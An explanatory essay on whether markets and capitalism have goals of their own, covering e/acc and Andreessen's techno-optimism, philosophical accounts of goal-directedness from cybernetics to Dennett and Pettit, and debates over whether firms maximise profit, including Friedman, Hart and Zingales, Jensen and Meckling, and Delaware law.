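# Whether markets and capitalism as a whole pursue goals

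## Where does the question come from, and what exactly does it ask?

People often speak of markets and capitalism as though they wanted things. Commentators describe what "the market" fears, and campaigners complain that capitalism demands growth. Most of this is harmless shorthand, but some writers mean it more or less literally. They hold that the economy as a whole steers towards an end, such as profit or growth, and would keep doing so whatever the people in it wanted. Others see only a stable pattern in outcomes, which many people and firms produce while pursuing their own goals. Economists, Marxists and philosophers have long argued about versions of this question, and writers concerned with artificial intelligence have recently argued both sides of it.

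Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 and wants technology and markets to advance as fast as possible. One of its early texts, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, appeared in July 2022 in the newsletter of "Beff Jezos", the pen name of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. It argues from physics that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more energy, and that life is one product of this tendency. Intelligence does the same thing faster, because it lets a living creature spot patterns that help it gain resources. States and companies are "meta-organisms", wholes made of many agents, and they compete for resources inside a larger whole, civilisation. Under capitalism, resources flow to whichever of them is useful to civilisation, so the text concludes that capitalism is "a form of intelligence". The movement's task is to follow the "will of the universe"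 (quotation marks in the original) towards larger and cleverer civilisations that use more energy. In practice, that means letting the system adapt by itself, with little regulation.

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen (2023), puts the idea more plainly. It calls the market economy "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence". Technology and markets together make what Andreessen, borrowing a term from the philosopher Nick Land, calls the techno-capital machine. He describes an upward spiral in which falling prices leave buyers with money to spend, their new demand draws in entrepreneurs, and the entrepreneurs' new products start the cycle again. The manifesto is more cautious than the e/acc notes, though. Andreessen writes of the machine that "It serves us", and a machine that serves people need not have any goal besides theirs, whereas a will of the universe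 would exist whether or not anybody shared it.

Some critics accept this description of the economy but reach the opposite verdict. A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than any human, and it is misaligned if its goals conflict with human ones. Leggett, in *Feeding the Beast*, suggested that corporate capitalism may already be a misaligned superintelligence whose single goal is a return to capital, and Owocki (2026), in *Aligned Economic Systems*, made the same charge against the global economy. Admirers and critics therefore both assume that the economy is a single system, more intelligent than anyone in it, that moves toward some outcome of its own accord, but they disagree about whether that outcome is good.

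### Markets, firms, capital and capitalism

*Capitalist institutions*, part of CORE Econ's online economics textbook, defines a market as an arrangement through which people voluntarily exchange goods or services. By this definition, an auction website and the illegal arms trade are both markets, but wartime food rationing is not, because the government decides who gets what.

In the same textbook, a firm is an organisation in which private owners of capital goods hire people, direct their work and sell the product to make a profit. Capital goods are the durable and costly inputs to production other than labour, such as ovens, lorries and buildings. Profit is a firm's revenue minus its costs. Economists usually include in those costs the income the owners could have earned by putting their money elsewhere, so a firm with zero "economic profit" still gives its owners an ordinary return. When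 owners reinvest profit to increase their stock of capital, economists call this capital accumulation.

This definition of a firm already includes the intention to make a profit, so CORE Econ leaves out non-profit organisations, employee-owned cooperatives and state railways. Under this definition, "firms seek profit" is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about how actual companies behave. To ask whether companies pursue profit, we have to define a firm simply as a business that hires people and sells what they make, and leave its aims open.

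Capitalism is much harder to define. "There is no agreement upon how or whether to define it", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Capitalism* (2026). Many people would name a cluster of features: private owners hold the productive assets, workers sell their labour for wages, markets govern where resources go, investment is largely in private hands, and producers aim at profit. But each of these features on its own is far older than anything historians would call capitalism. People also disagree about its scope. The philosopher Nancy Fraser regards capitalism as a way of organising a whole society, one that depends on unpaid care at home, on nature and on stable political institutions, even though the economy may appear separate from them.

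The common list is an adequate working definition, but it leaves unclear what would have the goal. CORE Econ points out that countries combine private property, markets and firms with families and governments in very different ways, so capitalism is strictly a class of systems. A class of systems cannot have a goal, so if anything here does, it must be a particular market, a particular national economy or the world economy.

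Rival theories of capitalism also disagree about what drives it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey shows. In the account that descends from Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman, it is consumers' preferences. The sociologist Max Weber pointed to a culture of work and saving that people absorb and live by, and Joseph Schumpeter to the risk-taking entrepreneur. John Maynard Keynes emphasised investors' expectations about an uncertain future, and Karl Marx the relentless accumulation of capital itself. Karl Polanyi held that states had deliberately created the free market. If he was right, some of its apparent purpose might belong to the people who built it.

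Even the word "capital" means different things to different authors. It can mean machines and buildings. Marx insisted that it was a social relation between those who own the means of production and those who must work for wages. Keynes thought of it as an asset whose money value depends on the returns people expect from it. The claim that capital seeks its own growth could therefore make sense under one of these meanings but not another.

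### Four claims that people run together

Jahan and Mahmud (2018), in *What Is Capitalism?*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, give the motive to make a profit as the essential motive of capitalism. They illustrate it with Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker, and Andreessen quotes the same lines. But Smith's baker is a person, and the motive is the baker's. To call it the motive of capitalism is to pass from a tradesman to an entire economic system without any step in between. An introductory explainer can afford this. An argument about whether capitalism has goals cannot, because at least four different claims are available:

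1. People in the economy have goals.
2. Firms have goals.
3. The economy as a whole behaves as if it maximised something.
4. The economy as a whole has a goal, and that goal guides what happens in it.

A goal here means a condition that a system acts to bring about, by different means when circumstances differ.

Suppose that bread runs short in a city and the price of a loaf rises to €2. The figures that follow come from CORE Econ's *Short-run and long-run equilibria*, which describes a city with fifty bakeries. One of them bakes 120 loaves a day at an average cost of €1.75, so it makes 25 cents a loaf, or €30 a day. The owner calculates that new equipment would raise capacity to 200 loaves and lower the average cost to €1.71, for a profit of €58 a day at the current price, and decides to invest. Other owners make the same calculation, and newcomers open bakeries because they also expect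 a profit. Together they bake enough bread to end the shortage, although none of them set out to do so, and the price drops to €1.74. The first owner now makes only 3 cents a loaf, or €6 a day, but would be losing a cent on every loaf if the bakery had stayed small.

The people in this example clearly have goals. The customers want breakfast. The owner wants a better income and would seek it another way, perhaps by selling cakes or opening a second shop, if the new equipment were unavailable.

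A further question is whether the bakery itself has goals. In a shop with one owner, saying that it does adds little, since "the bakery wants to expand" means the same as "the owner wants to expand". It adds more if the bakery is a company with 300 employees, a board and a five-year plan. The founder retires, the managers change, and people who may not care about the plan continue to carry it out. One can then ask whether expansion is the company's own goal or only a convenient name for what certain directors and shareholders want. Philosophers call a group, such as a company or a state, a "group agent" if it meets the conditions of agency as a single body.

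The as-if claim concerns only the outcome of the bread market as a whole. An economist may be able to find some quantity that is as large as possible where the market settles, such as the total benefit that buyers and sellers get from trading. That quantity is an as-if objective because maximising it would produce the observed outcome, whether or not anyone is trying to maximise it. Similarly, a hanging chain settles into the shape with the least potential energy without having that as a goal.

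If a market has an as-if objective, it may be quite different from the traders' own goals. CORE Econ's model of a cake market shows how large the difference can be. Each maker spends 50 + 0.18*q*² a day to produce *q* cakes. A maker who cannot influence the price *P* earns most by baking until the cost of one more cake, 0.36*q*, equals *P*. Buyers' demand follows *P* = 12 − 0.006*Q*, where *Q* is the total number of cakes. With twenty makers, the price settles at 9, and each maker bakes 25 cakes and earns a profit of 62.5 a day. Those profits attract new makers until no economic profit remains. By then there are sixty makers, the price is 6, and total output has risen from 500 cakes a day to 1,000. Every maker maximises profit throughout, yet their combined profit falls from 1,250 a day to zero, so an observer who saw only the totals would probably not guess that every maker was pursuing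 profit.

The boldest claim is that the market, or the economy around it, has a goal of its own that helps to explain what the bakers do. On this view, the newcomers arrived because the system was short of bread, or because capital was seeking a return, and their private reasons were only the means by which the system reached its goal. One reason to take this view seriously is that supply might have recovered even if the city council had refused to license new bakeries. Vans might have brought bread in from the next town, or cafés might have started to bake their own. If supply recovers by one route when another is blocked, the market begins to resemble a system that pursues a goal by different means. But at each step somebody would have seen a gain and taken it, so the same facts also fit a pattern produced by many people responding separately to prices.

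Anyone who claims that markets or capitalism pursue a goal must also say what the goal is. The e/acc notes name the growth of civilisation, Leggett names the return to capital, and the bread story suggests loaves on the shelves. These goals can conflict. In the cake market, supply doubled as economic profit vanished, so any evidence there for a goal of plentiful cake is not evidence for a goal of high profit.

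### Where the disagreement lies

Hardly anyone denies that people in the economy have goals. It is open to dispute whether a company can have goals beyond those of its members, and whether companies actually pursue profit. Whether a whole market behaves as if it maximised something is a more technical question. The answer depends on which quantity is meant and on the conditions of the market, and economists can settle parts of the question by proof.

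The claim that the whole has a guiding goal is the most contested, and none of the other claims establishes it. Every driver in a traffic jam wants to get home, but it does not follow that the jam wants anything. The hanging chain shows that behaving as if maximising something is not enough either. Anyone who believes in a guiding goal therefore needs a separate argument for it. The e/acc notes try to base one on natural selection among competing organisations.

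Hayek, whose work Andreessen invokes against central planning, denied the claim. In the second volume of *Law, Legislation, and Liberty* (1976), he wrote that a household, a farm or an enterprise allocates its means by a single plan among ends that it ranks by importance. The market order, he wrote, "serves no such single order of ends" and is really a network of many interlaced economies. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017) reproduces the passage. In a 1968 paper for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank, Hayek had already proposed keeping the word "economy" for orders that serve specified ends and calling the market order a "catallaxy".

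Andreessen could accept most of this, since a discovery machine that serves its users need not rank any ends itself. The e/acc notes are harder to reconcile with it. For Hayek, a single order of ends required a plan that ranks them, and nobody draws up such a plan for a market. In the notes, a lasting bias in nature towards greater and smarter civilisations is enough to justify speaking of a will, even without a plan. The disagreement is therefore partly about markets and partly about what having a goal requires.

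## What does it take for something to have a goal?

Philosophers and scientists have defended several positions between Hayek's demand for a plan and the e/acc notes' bias in nature. Most of them rest on an old idea, which William James illustrated in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) by comparing Romeo with iron filings near a magnet. The filings move straight towards the magnet, and if a card is in the way, they stay pressed against it. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet, but if a wall is in the way, he climbs it. The filings follow a fixed path whether or not it ends at the magnet, while Romeo will take almost any path that leads to Juliet.

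James's contrast shows what to look for, but it does not explain what makes Romeo go round the obstacle. Four accounts offer explanations, and they differ even on whether a thermostat, a river running downhill and an ordinary person have goals.

### Steering by error

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow looked for a definition of purpose that would cover both animals and machines. The paper grew out of war work. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

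"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines a goal as a final condition in which a thing reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. In the strict sense that is the paper's main focus, behaviour is directed at a goal if the remaining distance from that condition controls what the thing does next. Engineers call this negative feedback, because the signal works against the error. A torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose of this kind. A clock does not, because it does not move towards a final condition, even though somebody made it for a purpose and it runs in an orderly way. The paper also recognises cruder cases of goal-directed behaviour, such as a frog that strikes at a fly too quickly to correct its aim.

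The best evidence in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) that one description fits both bodies and machines is that both can fail in a similar way. When a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, tries to lift a glass of water, the hand swings from side to side, more widely as the glass nears the mouth, until the water spills. A machine that chases a moving light swings in much the same way if it overcorrects each time it misses.

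A thermostat and its boiler are a model case. If the thermostat is set to 20°C in a room at 17°C, the boiler comes on, and when the room reaches 20°C, it goes off. A river fails the test. Gravity supplies its energy from moment to moment, which for Rosenblueth and colleagues makes its behaviour passive, and no signal from the sea alters its course. If a landslide blocks the valley, the water rises until it spills over the lowest point, and it would do so even if the valley did not lead to the sea.

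People meet the feedback test when they reach for a glass, but feedback can't guide some human goals all the way to the result. A woman who writes a will may want her niece to have the house. She can correct the wording as she drafts it, but she can't do anything if the house goes to someone else after her death.

The account also has trouble with simple things, such as a lake fed by a steady stream. When the water rises above its usual level, more pours over the outlet and the level falls back. When the level drops, less pours out and the lake refills. Every departure causes its own correction, yet few people would say that the lake aims at that level. Excluding the lake requires adding a condition that there be a separate part, like the thermostat's sensor, that measures the error and triggers the response, and many things that settle into an equilibrium have no such part.

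Feedback accounts of purpose in biology have fallen out of favour, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996). Their supporters used feedback to explain how an animal keeps its temperature steady, but even they needed natural selection to explain why the animal has the machinery for doing so.

### What a thing is there for

In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright developed that second half into a separate account. He proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X being there. This looks circular, since an effect seems to explain its own cause.

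Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, uses zebra stripes to show how a trait's past effects can explain why it exists now, without any cause running backwards in time. Biting flies avoid landing on striped surfaces, so striped zebras left more offspring than plain ones in the past, and that is part of the reason zebras have stripes today. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, summarises the version of this account that the philosopher Ruth Millikan made standard, in which a thing's functions are the effects for which selection favoured its ancestors.

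History also distinguishes a thing's function from a lucky use. Noses hold up spectacles, but that is not why we have them. History also explains how something can keep its function when it malfunctions. A stopped heart can't pump blood, but that is still its function, because function depends on the heart's past rather than its present ability. Likewise, a thermostat with a broken sensor is still for keeping a room at a steady temperature, since manufacturers go on making thermostats because earlier ones did this. By the feedback account, the broken thermostat has lost its purpose because it no longer corrects any error. A river has no comparable history. It exists because of rain and slope, not because earlier rivers reached the sea.

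With people, the account works best for parts and habits, whose functions don't settle what the person as a whole wants. Hearts have functions, and so presumably does hunger. Garson also counts learning as a kind of selection. For example, an infant's piercing cry persists because the infant discovers that it brings its father more reliably than a soft one. Functions with different origins can conflict. The brain's reward system may have an evolved function of pursuing food and sex, and a learned function of pursuing cocaine to the exclusion of both.

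More generally, functions differ from goals. A function explains why something is there, whereas a goal, as James understood it, shows in what a thing does when something gets in its way. Stripes have a function, but they do not rearrange themselves if the flies start to bite somewhere else. Anyone who argues from selection to a goal therefore has to show more than that the thing has a function.

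Philosophers also disagree about how far selection extends. Garson thinks that a thing can acquire a function without reproducing, merely by outlasting its rivals through something it does. On this view, brain cells could acquire functions, and perhaps some social institutions could too. The usual objection is that the view would also give functions to rocks on a beach. Soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, but nobody thinks that the function of hardness is to resist erosion. Garson first replied that selection needs a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and that scattered rocks don't affect one another in this way. Critics then gave examples of rocks that do, in a heap that the waves grind together, a rockfall and a rock tumbler. Garson conceded that the reply needed substantial revision.

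Roloff and others would go back to requiring reproduction, but Garson points out that this still lets in odd cases. Clay crystals can probably undergo a kind of natural selection. The philosopher Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that, by an accident of its design, copies smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones, though few people want to say that the smoothness has a purpose.

### The intentional stance

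In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) started from how we predict what things will do, rather than from how they are built or where they came from. He distinguished three strategies. The first, the physical stance, is to find out what a thing is made of and apply the laws of physics. The second, the design stance, is to assume that it will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but this method fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium.

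The intentional stance assumes more, because it treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively really has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them.

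The predictions need not be exact. A chess player typically has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, and the intentional stance narrows the prediction to those few. An observer using it may also be able to predict confidently which stocks a trader will avoid, though not exactly which ones the trader will buy.

Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler once it "believes" that the room is warm enough, though he thought it about as poor an example of a believer as one could find. The same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat. But an engineer could give it an eye that recognises shivering people, some facts about geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition would make the device harder to use for anything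 but heating rooms, and make it more natural to say that it has beliefs about the particular room it heats. Dennett saw no point between the thermostat and a human being at which real belief begins.

Dennett's closest case to a river is lightning. An electrician told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path, and used this idea to work out how to protect Dennett's water pump. For a river, "water runs downhill" makes the same correct predictions as "the river wants to reach the sea", but it is simpler and is also right where talk of wanting gives the wrong prediction. An agent that wanted to reach the sea would climb over a low ridge in its way, but a river fills the hollow in front of the ridge and may stay there as a lake.

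No other way of predicting people's behaviour in daily life seriously competes with the intentional stance. In Dennett's example, Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, repeats the caller's news that he is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour, and asks him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people in it, one holding a bottle. A being that knew only physics would have to calculate every turn and touch of the brakes to reach the same conclusion.

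### Real patterns

Dennett argues that someone who could predict everything we do from physics would still miss something real if they did not see our goals. He is answering the worry that we credit things with goals only because we know too little to do without them. An engineer who understands a thermostat has no need to say that it believes anything, and a good enough physicist might have no need to say it of us. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones index from the motions of particles. They watch a broker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they foresee each movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But if they do not also see that the broker could have placed the order in countless other ways, or that somebody else could have placed it, with the same effect on what followed, they miss the broker's wish to buy. The example does not address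 whether the market itself wishes for anything.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) made this more precise with a grid of 900 dots, each black or white. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. One of his pictures is almost entirely regular stripes, so "ten black, ten white, and so on" plus a short list of stray dots describes it in far fewer bits. As the number of stray dots grows, so does the list, until the description is no shorter than the dot-by-dot version. A pattern is real, by this definition, if some description of the data takes fewer bits than listing all of it, whether or not anybody has found that description.

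The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a more interesting case. It uses a grid of squares that are each on or off. At each step, a square turns on or stays on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are, and otherwise turns off or stays off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the future of the grid without error. One can also build a computer out of the shapes that move around on the grid, and have it play chess. Such a machine might occupy around ten trillion squares, and predicting its next move by Conway's rule would mean following them through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who knows that the machine is trying to win can look for a good move instead, though they will occasionally be wrong.

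In this sense a goal can be real even though every square obeys a rule that doesn't involve goals. Citing the goal lets us make predictions that a lower-level description would miss or yield only with enormous effort. Dennett did not think the thing must also contain a blueprint of the pattern, since many small causes might together produce it, "as if by a hidden hand". The philosopher Jerry Fodor disagreed, and held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains matching structures.

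Dennett accepted that more than one such pattern may be real at once. Two people might use rival accounts of a woman's beliefs and desires to predict her actions, disagree about some important cases, and still predict about equally well over the years. There would then be no deeper fact about which account described her real beliefs.

However, an efficient description can show that a pattern is real without showing that anything has a goal. The grid of dots, for example, has real stripes but no goal. A description is evidence of a goal only if including the goal helps make the description efficient, and no equally good description leaves it out.

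### A robot and a sunflower

In *Five elements of group agency*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2023) adds that an agent must pursue its goals according to representations it forms of its surroundings. Altner (2022) points out in *Group Agency, Constitutivism and Responsibility* that the theory Pettit developed with Christian List draws on Dennett's intentional stance. Pettit, though, says more than Dennett does about what an agent must be like.

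His simplest example is a robot that stands bottles, cups and glasses upright on a table. Suppose a bottle is lying on its side near the far edge. The robot's receptors scan the table and register the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction, which changes the robot's internal state. That state starts the wheels, grippers and levers moving and keeps guiding them as the bottle rolls, until the bottle is standing. A cup that had fallen over in the near corner would have required quite different movements.

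The robot's goal is whatever stays the same through all this, which is that things end up standing. No particular arm movement can be the goal, since the robot makes a different one for each object. Its representations are the internal states that vary with what is on the table and shape what the robot does. They need not be pictures or sentences. Bad lighting may cause the robot to represent a glass in the wrong place, which Pettit treats as a failure of belief. Or the robot may locate the glass correctly and then knock it to the floor, which is a failure of action. Neither failure matters much if the robot is reliable under normal conditions.

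A robot must cope with many different objects to count as having the goal of setting them upright, because otherwise we could explain its behaviour without that goal. If it could set only one kind of bottle upright, in one place, we could explain everything it did by saying that its arm swings upwards when somebody switches it on. The bottle might end up upright only because of where it lay. Once the objects and their positions vary, we can still explain the results by the goal, but not by any single movement.

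The same reasoning applies to changes inside the robot. If one wheel sticks and the robot compensates with another, or if an engineer fits a new gripper and the bottles still end up standing, the result does not depend on one particular chain of parts. Pettit explicitly requires this of groups, which must keep adjusting their attitudes in an orderly way even when their members change. This tolerance for change has limits, since no robot works without power and an unconscious person pursues nothing.

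Jonathan Bennett made a related point, which he called the unity condition, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. A hungry animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers all and only these episodes, but "it wants food" does. With a thermostat, a single switching mechanism already explains every case, so attributing wants to it unifies nothing further.

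Pettit contrasts the robot with a sunflower, which reliably turns to face the sun. He does not deny that the sunflower pursues a purpose, but he thinks it is not an agent because it has to cope only with changes in the sun's angle. A thermostat presumably belongs with the sunflower, since it has one kind of response to one kind of change. Pettit relies on intuition to decide which variations are significant enough for agency, so the line between the sunflower and the robot is vague. Even so, the sunflower shows that a thing might steer towards an end in some limited sense without being an agent, so someone can say that capitalism has a goal without believing that it thinks.

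### The stone that maximises its rest

We can attribute a goal to anything by looking at what it did and calling that its goal. If a stone lies on a hillside all day, we can say that it is maximising its time at rest. If it rolls down in the evening, we can say instead that it wanted a day's rest followed by a roll. Dennett raised this objection to his own view, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. If fitting a goal to behaviour in this way were enough for having one, everything would have goals, and saying that capitalism has them would tell us nothing new.

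Dennett replied that the intentional stance gives us no new predictive power in the lectern's case. We already knew that the lectern would stay where it was, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. His work on patterns helps explain why this fails. One could "describe" a picture of 900 dots with the short name F, but a system with a name for every possible picture would need names up to 900 bits long, so nothing is saved. A goal tailored to one course of events is like such a name, because all the information about what happened has gone into the choice of goal.

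That rules out the stone, but not the hanging chain. "It minimises its potential energy" is short, accurate and true of every hanging chain, and we can say it before looking at the chain. So compression alone is not enough to show that something has a goal.

Another reply is to interfere with the system and see what happens. If somebody moves a stone, it rests in the new place, but if somebody knocks over a bottle that the robot has just righted, the robot rights it again. A marble in a bowl is harder to classify, because it returns to the bottom from every side. But it has only one way of getting there, and even a small barrier can stop it, much as the card stopped James's filings. The kind of robustness that indicates a goal requires a range of ways past a range of obstacles. None of these writers gives a figure for how wide those ranges must be.

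One could also require that the behaviour result from the system's use of information. The robot gets past obstacles because it has information about them and uses it to select its movements, and nothing in the marble or the chain does the same. This requirement excludes most of the awkward cases, but it may exclude too much. If a hidden hand can produce a real pattern of the intentional kind, as Dennett thought, it would be rash to insist on a particular part that does the representing. Dennett expected versatile behaviour to require considerable internal complexity, so in practice the same systems may often meet both requirements.

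Some theorists instead look for the source of goals outside the thing that has them. The biologist Daniel McShea and colleagues hold that behaviour is goal-directed when a larger field guides it, as a gradient of gene expression guides the cells of an embryo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics find this too permissive. The theory would seem to count a river as goal-directed, since gravity guides it in much the same way.

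### Tests for a market

None of the four accounts has won general agreement. Between them, though, they suggest some questions to ask of anyone who says that a market, or the economy around it, has a particular goal:

1. Can one name the goal in advance, and does it then predict events better, or far more cheaply, than a description of what the people and firms are each trying to do?
2. Does it predict them better than other goals that one might have named?
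3. If something blocks the usual route to the supposed goal, does the market get there by another, and does this hold for many kinds of obstacle?
4. Does the market still get there when different people and firms take over?
5. Does anything in the market register how far off the goal is, and does that signal drive the correction?
6. Does the market form representations of its surroundings that guide what it does and that could be mistaken?
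7. Does the market, or some feature of it, exist because earlier ones of its kind had the effect in question? A yes here would establish a function, which may still fall short of a goal.

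## Do firms pursue profit?

Many people who say that capitalism seeks profit mean that firms do, so this section looks at firms before those tests are applied to a whole market. Economists usually assume that a firm maximises its profit or, if the profits will arrive over many years, its market value, which is what those future profits are worth today. This assumption is surprising for a firm with a million shareholders, because they differ in age, wealth, patience and conscience.

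### Why every owner might want the same thing

Suppose two sisters own a company in equal shares. One wants to buy a boat this summer, and the other is saving for retirement. The company can choose a project that pays €100,000 now or one that pays €121,000 in a year, and anybody can borrow or lend at 10 per cent. The first project would give the sister who wants the boat €50,000 now. With the second, she could borrow €55,000 now and repay the loan next year with her half of the proceeds. The sister who is saving would have €60,500 in a year from the second project, compared with €55,000 if she lent her €50,000 from the first. Both sisters therefore want the project with the higher value today.

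Economists extend this argument from dates to risks by assuming complete markets, in which people can trade a claim to payment at any date and in any circumstances, such as a euro payable next year only if there is a drought. They also assume perfect competition, so that no firm is large enough to affect prices. Let *p* be the list of prices and *y* the firm's production plan, with inputs counted as negative. The plan's market value is then *p·y*. An owner who has a share *θ* of the firm and other wealth *w* can afford any bundle of goods *x* for which

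*p·x* ≤ *w* + *θ*(*p·y*).

A firm's plan affects what its owners can afford only through the plan's market value. A plan with a higher value lets every owner buy anything they could have bought before and more, so they all prefer it, whatever their tastes and even if none of them wants profit for its own sake.

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) points out that both assumptions matter. Suppose a farmer owns shares in a company that can develop either a boat engine or an irrigation pump, and nobody sells drought insurance. The engine would give the company a higher market value, but the farmer may prefer the pump because it would pay dividends in the years when the crops fail. If drought insurance were available, the farmer could vote for the engine and buy insurance with the extra money.

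Market power also divides a firm's owners. A shareholder of General Motors who is about to buy one of its cars may want it to charge less, and a shareholder who works there may want it to pay higher wages, even if that reduces profit. In a perfectly competitive market, these disagreements would not arise, because the company could not influence the price of cars or the going wage.

### Owners with a conscience

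Milton Friedman defended shareholder primacy, the doctrine that directors should run a company in the interest of its shareholders, without relying on this theorem. In *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970), he argued that an executive is the owners' employee and should run the business as they wish. He thought owners generally want "to make as much money as possible" within the law and ethical custom. In his view, an executive who gives up profit for a social cause is spending other people's money, in effect taxing them without having been elected to do so. He argued that shareholders who care about the cause can donate their own money, and that governments can deal with pollution.

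In Friedman's argument, a company gets its goal from its owners. He accepted that people might set up a corporation to run a hospital or a school, and that its manager would then have a goal other than profit.

Hart and Zingales agree that a company should serve its owners, but they deny that the owners want only money. Shareholders are ordinary people, some of whom buy electric cars or pay extra for free-range chicken. Someone who would spend $100 to prevent $120 worth of pollution would presumably want her company to do the same. Friedman's answer works for charity, since shareholders can give away their dividends as easily as the company could give away its profits. It works less well when a company does harm that its shareholders cannot undo. For example, Walmart's owners could spend their dividends on gun control, but it might be more effective for Walmart to stop selling the high-capacity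 magazines that killers have used in mass shootings.

In their model, a company chooses between a dirty technology that earns $150 and does $60 of damage to outsiders, and a clean one that earns $100 and does none. The clean technology is better for society, by $100 to $90. Each shareholder gives the damage a weight *λ* between 0 and 1, but only when he feels responsible for the decision. He votes for the clean technology if 100 > 150 − 60*λ*, so *λ* must exceed 5/6. More generally, *λ* must exceed the profit forgone divided by the damage avoided. If the clean technology earned only $90, the company would give up a dollar of profit for each dollar of damage it prevented, much as if it had given the money to charity. No shareholder would then strictly prefer the clean technology, and Friedman's conclusion would hold.

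In the $100 case, the shareholder must care about harm to strangers almost as much as about his own money. But even if most shareholders do, the company may still end up using the dirty technology. Suppose the board plans to choose the clean technology, so the company is worth $100. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy it for $120 and says he will force out the remaining shareholders at a price equivalent to $110 once he is in control. A small shareholder knows that his decision will almost certainly not affect the result, so he hardly feels responsible for it. If the bid succeeds, he gets more by selling than by being forced out. If it fails, he still gets the bidder's price and can buy his shares back for less. Everybody sells, and the bidder makes $30 by switching to the dirty technology.

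The reverse takeover doesn't happen, because a bidder with a conscience would have to pay $150 for a dirty company that would be worth only $100 once clean. Hart and Zingales call the resulting tendency "amoral drift". The argument depends on their assumption that people weigh the harm only when they feel responsible for it. They cite two experiments as evidence for this. In one, half the subjects preferred to avoid deciding whether to share money. In the other, 10 to 25 per cent of households did not answer the door after being warned that a fundraiser might call.

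Because of this drift, a company could behave as though it wanted nothing but profit even if most of its owners would have voted for something else. Its behaviour would then reflect the rules for transferring control. Hart and Zingales concede, however, that such takeovers have largely ended in the United States. Delaware's courts have made offers with two such different prices very difficult, and "poison pills", which make a hostile takeover prohibitively expensive, in effect force a bidder to win a shareholder vote first. Hart and Zingales suspect that some drift continues because directors and fund managers wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximise value.

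Tougher competition can reduce the profit that shareholders give up by refusing to pollute. Suppose a company can make ten units at a cost of $4 each with a dirty technology or $6 each with a clean one. At a price of $8, it earns $40 with the dirty technology or $20 with the clean one, so shareholders give up $20 by choosing the latter. If competition pushes the price down to $5, the company earns $10 with the dirty technology and would do better to close than to use the clean one. Shareholders then give up only $10 by refusing to pollute, so more of them may vote to do so. But Hart and Zingales add that managers and workers might fight to keep the company open, and that poorer shareholders might be less generous.

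### A firm with no aims at all

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, rejected the idea that a firm has aims of its own. They described it as a legal fiction that connects contracts among owners, managers, workers, lenders, suppliers and customers. In their view, the firm's behaviour is the balance that results from these people's conflicting aims. They observed that people rarely treat the wheat market as a person with intentions, and they thought it equally mistaken to treat a firm as one.

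"Theory of the Firm" (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) describes a manager who owns all of her business. Every dollar the business spends on a grander office costs her a dollar. If she sells 40 per cent of the shares to outsiders, it costs her only 60 cents, so she has reason to spend more. Investors expect this and pay less for the shares, so she may agree to audits or other limits on her spending to get a better price. If the company then seems to pursue profit, that is because these contracts have partly aligned her interests with the investors'.

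This explains why companies might pursue profit to different degrees, depending on who runs them and under what terms. It is less useful for explaining how a company can keep to a plan while its managers and shareholders change, which is one reason some philosophers regard companies as group agents. Jensen and Meckling's comparison is also awkward for anyone who thinks companies have goals but finds it absurd to say that markets do, because it treats companies and markets as the same kind of thing.

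### What the law requires

American companies can choose which state's corporate law governs them, and many of the largest choose Delaware's. Under Delaware law, directors owe fiduciary duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors' Fiduciary Duties* (2024), by Orrick, a law firm that defended Meta, describes this as a duty to maximise the corporation's long-term value.

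Courts rarely enforce a duty to maximise shareholder value against an honest board, because the business judgment rule generally leaves business decisions to directors. According to Hart and Zingales, the rule protects boards from most suits unless they enrich themselves or openly admit that they are not maximising value. When Martin Shkreli's drug company, Turing, raised the price of Daraprim fifty-fold, he said that Delaware law required him to do everything he could to maximise his shareholders' financial return. Hart and Zingales think he was wrong, and that he could have kept the price down without fear of a lawsuit by pointing to the damage an increase would do to the company's reputation.

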